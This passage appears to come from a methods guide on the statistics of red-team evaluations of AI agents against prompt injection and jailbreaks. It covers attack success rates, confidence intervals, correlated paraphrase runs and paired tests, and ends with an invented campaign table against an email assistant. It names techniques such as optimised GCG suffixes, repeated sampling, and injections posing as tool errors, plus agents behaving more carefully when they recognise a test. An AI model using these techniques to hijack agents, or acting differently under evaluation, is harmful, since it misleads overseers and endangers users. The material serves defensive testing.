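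To measure how well attacks work on new tasks, testers should hold out whole user tasks and whole attacker goals, and report separately on scenarios in which both are new. If they hold out a quarter of each, both are new in only about a sixteenth of the scenarios, or roughly 59 of AgentDojo's 949. Holding out scenarios at random isn't enough, because AgentDojo pairs each user task with about ten goals, and practically every scenario in a random fifth will share its user task with scenarios used in the search. Testers should also hold out entry points, for example by testing an injection tuned on email bodies in calendar entries or error messages that the search didn't use.

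A developer can test a defence by holding out a technique, such as imitating system notices. This means removing every example of it from the data used to train or adjust the defence, then attacking the defence with that technique. Because injections often combine several techniques, the developer has to use labels based on the finished text to find every example that contains the held-out one.

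## Confidence intervals, sample sizes and what to report

Even a test on held-out scenarios estimates a rate from a limited number of runs. The error in that estimate depends on how many runs there were, how similar they were, and which rate the tester wants to know.

### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al.) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

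A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B fails the test of coherence. Generation Exploitation, which varies the model's sampling settings, scored 89%, and GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG drew only one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is better.

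Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random sampling. They got at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. Any new attack evaluated by ASR@k should therefore beat simple repetition with the same k.

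Measurements of attack success rate (ASR) are invalid when the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded makes different errors on different agents. In an illustration from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge makes more false positives on the second. Collecting more data would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct this error.

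### Attempts, scenarios and the wider population

Dinu and Zeba distinguish a rate pooled over attempts from a rate averaged over scenarios. The two are equal if every scenario has the same number of attempts, but a search that stops at its first success can make more attempts on some scenarios than on others. Suppose it succeeds on the first attempt in nine scenarios and fails on all 91 attempts in a tenth. The pooled rate is 9 successes in 100 attempts, or 9%, while the average of the ten scenarios' rates is 90%.

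Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a similar problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

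The tester also has to decide which scenarios the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Performance on the wider population is more uncertain because another tester might have chosen different questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

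### Intervals and the rule of three

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook interval for $n$ independent runs with observed success rate $\hat p$ is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. If no attack succeeds, this interval has zero width even when $n$ is only 20, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain to be immune.

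Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

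With no successes in $n$ trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$. In *Learning to Inject*, for example, one fixed template failed in all 144 scenarios against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives a 95% interval from 0% to 2.6%.

There is also a shortcut for a clean result. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ independent runs fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

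$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a one-sided 95% bound, which is slightly lower than the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval.

A test that produces no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failure either before or after safety training. Both rates are then below about 0.15%, but the tester can't tell whether training lowered the rate. ALE reverses the training's effect on the model's output scores until failures are common enough to count, then estimates the original rates from them. This needs more access to the model than most outside testers have.

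### Twenty scenarios with 25 paraphrases each

If a tester runs 25 paraphrases in each of 20 scenarios and none of the 500 runs succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the success rate.

This bound holds for the average rate over those 20 scenarios if each paraphrase was an independent draw from the mutator. It holds even if some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, because uneven rates with the same average make 500 failures in a row less likely.

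For a claim about other scenarios of the same kind, 0.6% is too optimistic. Paraphrases in one scenario share a user task, an attacker goal and an entry point, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency:

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu_s)}{\bar\mu(1-\bar\mu)},$$

where $\mu_s$ is the success rate in scenario $s$ and $\bar\mu$ is the average over the population of scenarios. It is 0 if every scenario has the same rate and 1 if each scenario always breaks or never does. With $m$ runs per scenario, correlation multiplies the variance of the overall rate by $1+(m-1)\rho$, called the design effect. The effective sample size is therefore

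$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.1$, the 500 runs carry about as much information as $500/3.4\approx147$ independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 2%. If paraphrases in the same scenario always produce the same result, only 20 independent trials remain and the bound is 13.9%.

| Correlation within scenarios | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound from beta-binomial model |
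|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 61 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The last column differs because the effective sample size matches the variance of the results, not the probability of seeing no successes. Kaur calls its use in a binomial formula a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model instead. This model draws each scenario's rate from a Beta distribution with parameters $a=\mu(1/\rho-1)$ and $b=(1-\mu)(1/\rho-1)$, where $\mu$ is the average rate. The chance that all $m$ runs in one scenario fail is then

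$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}.$$

For 20 scenarios, the tester raises this to the twentieth power and finds the $\mu$ that makes the result 5%. That $\mu$ is a tighter bound than the one from the effective sample size, but it relies on the Beta distribution having the right shape.

A tester can't tell from all-zero results which row of the table applies. Every scenario had 0 successes in 25, which a tester would expect from a secure agent whatever the correlation. The tester has to estimate $\rho$ from another test, such as one on an earlier version that sometimes failed, or report the bound for several values of $\rho$. The 13.9% bound is the safest because it assumes only that the scenarios are independent.

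### How strong the correlation may be

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) ran five paraphrases of one injection mechanism ten times each on GPT-4o. The paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points. This implies a correlation of about 0.8 between reruns of the same wording, so ten reruns of one wording carried roughly as much information as 1.2 independent runs. The estimate is rough because it is based on only five paraphrases.

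They also found that the same setup succeeded in 51 of 160 trials on one occasion and 64 of 160 on another. They call this a 13-point swing, but the difference is 13 successes, or 8 percentage points. A Wilson interval for either result would not account for variation from the choice of wordings or changes between test sessions.

Correlations measured in other kinds of test vary. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts about which individuals language models name. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which reduced 2,400 answers to an effective 407. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, each rule had about 45 question variants, and the correlation within rules was around 0.9. This left an effective sample of about 130 questions and made the confidence interval six times as wide as the naive one. Both correlations are above 0.1, so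 that value may be optimistic for paraphrased injections.

Adding runs to the same cluster has limited value. As *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out, the effective sample size within one cluster can't exceed $1/\rho$. If $\rho=0.1$, each scenario counts for at most ten independent trials and 20 scenarios count for at most 200, so the bound can't fall below 1.5%. Dividing the same 500 runs among 100 scenarios with five paraphrases each gives an effective sample size of 357 and a bound of 0.8%.

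*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point about rerunning identical questions. In an example where difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. Making the model less random doesn't remove this limit either. It can turn a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right, which increases the differences between questions.

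### Resampling scenarios and modelling the clusters

When some attacks have succeeded, a cluster bootstrap can account for correlation between runs of the same scenario without a formula. The tester draws 20 scenarios at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, keeps every run from each one drawn, and calculates the success rate. The tester repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of these rates gives the 95% confidence interval.

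Suppose 25 of the 500 runs succeeded, all in one scenario. The Wilson interval is 3.4% to 7.3%, but the bootstrap interval is 0% to 15%, because that one scenario may be missing from a resample or appear in it three times. The width of the interval also depends on the choice of cluster. *PACE* (2026), which evaluates a defence for agents with tools, resamples whole user tasks when several attacks share a task. AgentDojo's 949 scenarios share only 97 user tasks, so the Wilson intervals in *Learning to Inject*, which treat scenarios as independent, are probably too narrow.

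The bootstrap fails on all-zero data because every resample also has a rate of zero. Dinu and Zeba warn that the resulting interval, from 0% to 0%, is not evidence of certainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that simple bootstraps and normal intervals adjusted for clustering were too narrow in small samples. For these cases they suggest a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model, which estimates the average rate and the differences between clusters together. With few scenarios, the result depends partly on the prior, so the tester should try more than one.

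A mixed model extends this to several sources of variation at once. It treats the log-odds of a successful attempt as an overall level plus separate adjustments for the user task, the attacker goal and the wording. The estimated size of each kind of adjustment shows where the results vary most, and so where extra runs would help most.

Judges can be one of those sources. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models grade 141 responses from a chatbot safety benchmark. Terms involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall result. Grading more responses would not have reduced the part caused by a judge's general leniency or strictness. Using three judges and three versions of the grading prompt cut the standard error by 49%, while the largest design considered, with 120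 times the original number of calls, cut it by only about 5% more. This should be less of a problem for agents whose success a program can check.

### Paired tests for two agents

To find out whether one agent resists attacks better than another, or whether a new defence helped, it is best to run both versions on the same scenarios. A scenario that is easy to attack on both then has little effect on the comparison. *Who Gets Named* gave four models the same prompts and points out that widening the intervals for clustering would have been the wrong correction when comparing them, because the shared prompts made the comparison more precise.

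McNemar's test uses only the scenarios on which the two agents' results differ. If the agents are equally vulnerable, each of these scenarios is equally likely to favour either one.

In PIPETTE's retraining experiment, the most successful attack broke 19 of 40 scenarios on one copy of the model and 11 on the other. These totals could be strong evidence that the copies differ or almost none, depending on how many scenarios broke on both. If the 11 were all among the 19, the copies differed on eight scenarios, always in the same direction, and the two-sided p-value is $2\times0.5^8\approx0.008$. If no scenario broke on both copies, they differed on 30 scenarios, split 19 to 11, and the p-value is about 0.20.

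McNemar's test also assumes that the scenarios are independent. Pairing reduces the correlation between related scenarios but doesn't always remove it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of closely ranked models on exam questions in 14 subjects. The median design effect for the difference between two models was 1.88, but it was 31.5 for one pair whose gap came mainly from a few subjects. For agents, the tester can calculate the difference in success rate on each user task and bootstrap the tasks. *ASPI* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap of matched examples to compare injections in tool results with injections in replies to an agent's clarifying questions.

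Testing many defences makes it more likely that a useless one will appear to work. If ten useless defences each have a 5% chance of appearing to work and the tests are independent, at least one will about 40% of the time. *PACE* specifies the Holm correction for such comparisons. The tester multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer significant.

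Comparing models takes many runs when attacks rarely succeed. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,670 independent runs on each of two separately tested models.

### How much a clean result should change a belief

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing two hypotheses: an elevated success rate $p_u$ and an acceptable one $p_s=rp_u$. In the main examples $r=0.5$, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio of $n$ independent runs without a success is

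$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after a clean test. For $n=520$, the size of a well-known jailbreak benchmark, and an elevated rate of 1%, $\Lambda_0\approx0.073$. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the test, the elevated rate now has a probability of about 7%. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, $\Lambda_0\approx0.77$ and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%, because a clean test of fixed size is weaker evidence against a rarer failure.

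To reduce the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of their starting value, the tester needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln\!\big[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\big]}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{p_u(1-r)}.$$

The table gives the number of independent clean runs required when $r=0.5$. The last column uses only the elevated rate and comes from solving $(1-p_u)^n<0.05$ for $n$.

| Elevated rate | Odds fall by a factor of 2 | By a factor of 10 | By a factor of 100 | Chance of a clean result below 5% |
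|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |

How far the odds that an agent is unsafe must fall before it is approved depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe agent than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad and the starting odds are even, the odds must fall by a factor of 100.

Kaur's algebra is correct, but the numbers depend heavily on whether the runs are independent. In the worked example, 500 clean runs reduce the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 12 if all the runs are independent. The factor drops to about 3.5 with a correlation of 0.1 in the beta-binomial model, and to 1.1 with full agreement between paraphrases.

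The choice of $r$ also matters. At an elevated rate of 1%, the "acceptable" agent still fails once in 200 runs. The expected number of successes in 520 runs is 5.2 at the elevated rate and 2.6 at the acceptable rate, so observing only one success favours the acceptable rate by a factor of about seven. This is a sensible comparison of the two rates, but a developer who considers any hijacking unacceptable should choose a much smaller $r$. If $r=0$, one genuine success rules out the acceptable hypothesis, and a tenfold fall in the odds takes 230 clean runs instead of 458.

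### One adaptive campaign as one trial

Like Dinu and Zeba, Kaur counts each adaptive campaign as one trial, so the same measure applies to whole campaigns. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a vulnerable agent and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After $n$ independent campaigns without a success,

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

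If a campaign breaks vulnerable agents 90% of the time ($q_1=0.9$) and acceptable agents 10% of the time ($q_0=0.1$), one failed campaign lowers the odds that the agent is vulnerable by a factor of nine. A fixed test would need about 4,400 independent clean runs to provide as much evidence against a rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign instead breaks acceptable agents 85% of the time, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test. Campaigns count as independent only if each new one starts with no information from the earlier ones.

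Estimating $q_1$ requires a control that the tester already knows to be vulnerable, such as an earlier version of the agent with a confirmed weakness. An undefended agent that obeys almost any injection is a poor control, because a search that succeeds against it may still miss a subtle weakness.

The control needs enough trials too. If a search succeeds in nine of ten control campaigns, $q_1$ could plausibly be as low as 61%. With $q_0=0.1$, one failed campaign would then lower the odds by a factor of only 2.3 instead of nine. Estimating $q_0$ is at least as difficult, since it requires an agent that the tester can already call acceptable. The result may also be too reassuring if the tested agent recognises the evaluation and behaves more carefully than the control did.

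### A reporting table

Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between related runs. Testers already have most of this information and could report it in a short table.

The completed table below describes an invented campaign against an email assistant. The campaign has 60 scenarios with different user tasks and attacker goals, 15 for each of four consequences: sending a link, forwarding a file, deleting an event and making a payment. Intervals are 95% Wilson intervals unless labelled otherwise.

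| Item | Invented campaign |
|---|---|
| Target version | Email assistant 3.2, with a fixed model version, 14 tools and an injection filter |
| Threat model | The attacker writes one email, calendar entry, shared document or web page, and learns only whether the attack succeeded |
| Unit | One scenario with one adaptive search; each search counts as one trial |
| Counts | 9 of 60 scenarios broken; 6,000 attempts scored; another 48 attempts crashed and the tester reran them |
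| Budget | 100 attempts per scenario, continuing after a success; 12 million tokens from the attacker's model |
| ASR within 1 attempt | 1 of 60: 1.7% (0.3% to 8.9%) |
| ASR within 10 attempts | 4 of 60: 6.7% (2.6% to 15.9%) |
| ASR within 100 attempts | 9 of 60: 15.0% (8.1% to 26.1%) |
| Coverage | 11 combinations of entry point, technique and consequence; 5 techniques, 2 of them seen in only one scenario |
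| Worst technique | Imitated tool error, in 6 of the 9 broken scenarios; its best injection worked in 14 of 20 fresh runs (48% to 85%) |
| Payments | 0 of 15 scenarios broken; one-sided upper bound 18% |
| Held-out results | Five unchanged injections broke 2 of 30 new scenarios (1.8% to 21%); new searches broke 5 of 30 (7.3% to 34%) |
| Checker error | People read every reported success and removed two false ones; they found no missed success in 200 failed runs in which the agent had called the attacker's tool |
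| Known-vulnerable control | The same search broke 9 of 10 scenarios known to be vulnerable in version 2.8 |
| Claim supported | Within 100 attempts, this search can hijack version 3.2 in roughly 8% to 26% of similar scenarios |

The intervals for the main campaign are based on 60 scenarios, not on the 6,000 attempts made against them. A scenario broken within 1 attempt also counts as broken within 10 and 100, so the three rates are points on one curve and not separate tests. The results are not reassuring about payments, because finding no break in 15 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of breakable scenarios as high as 18%. Reaching a bound of 1% would take 299 independent payment scenarios without a success, or 29,900 agent runs at 100 attempts each.
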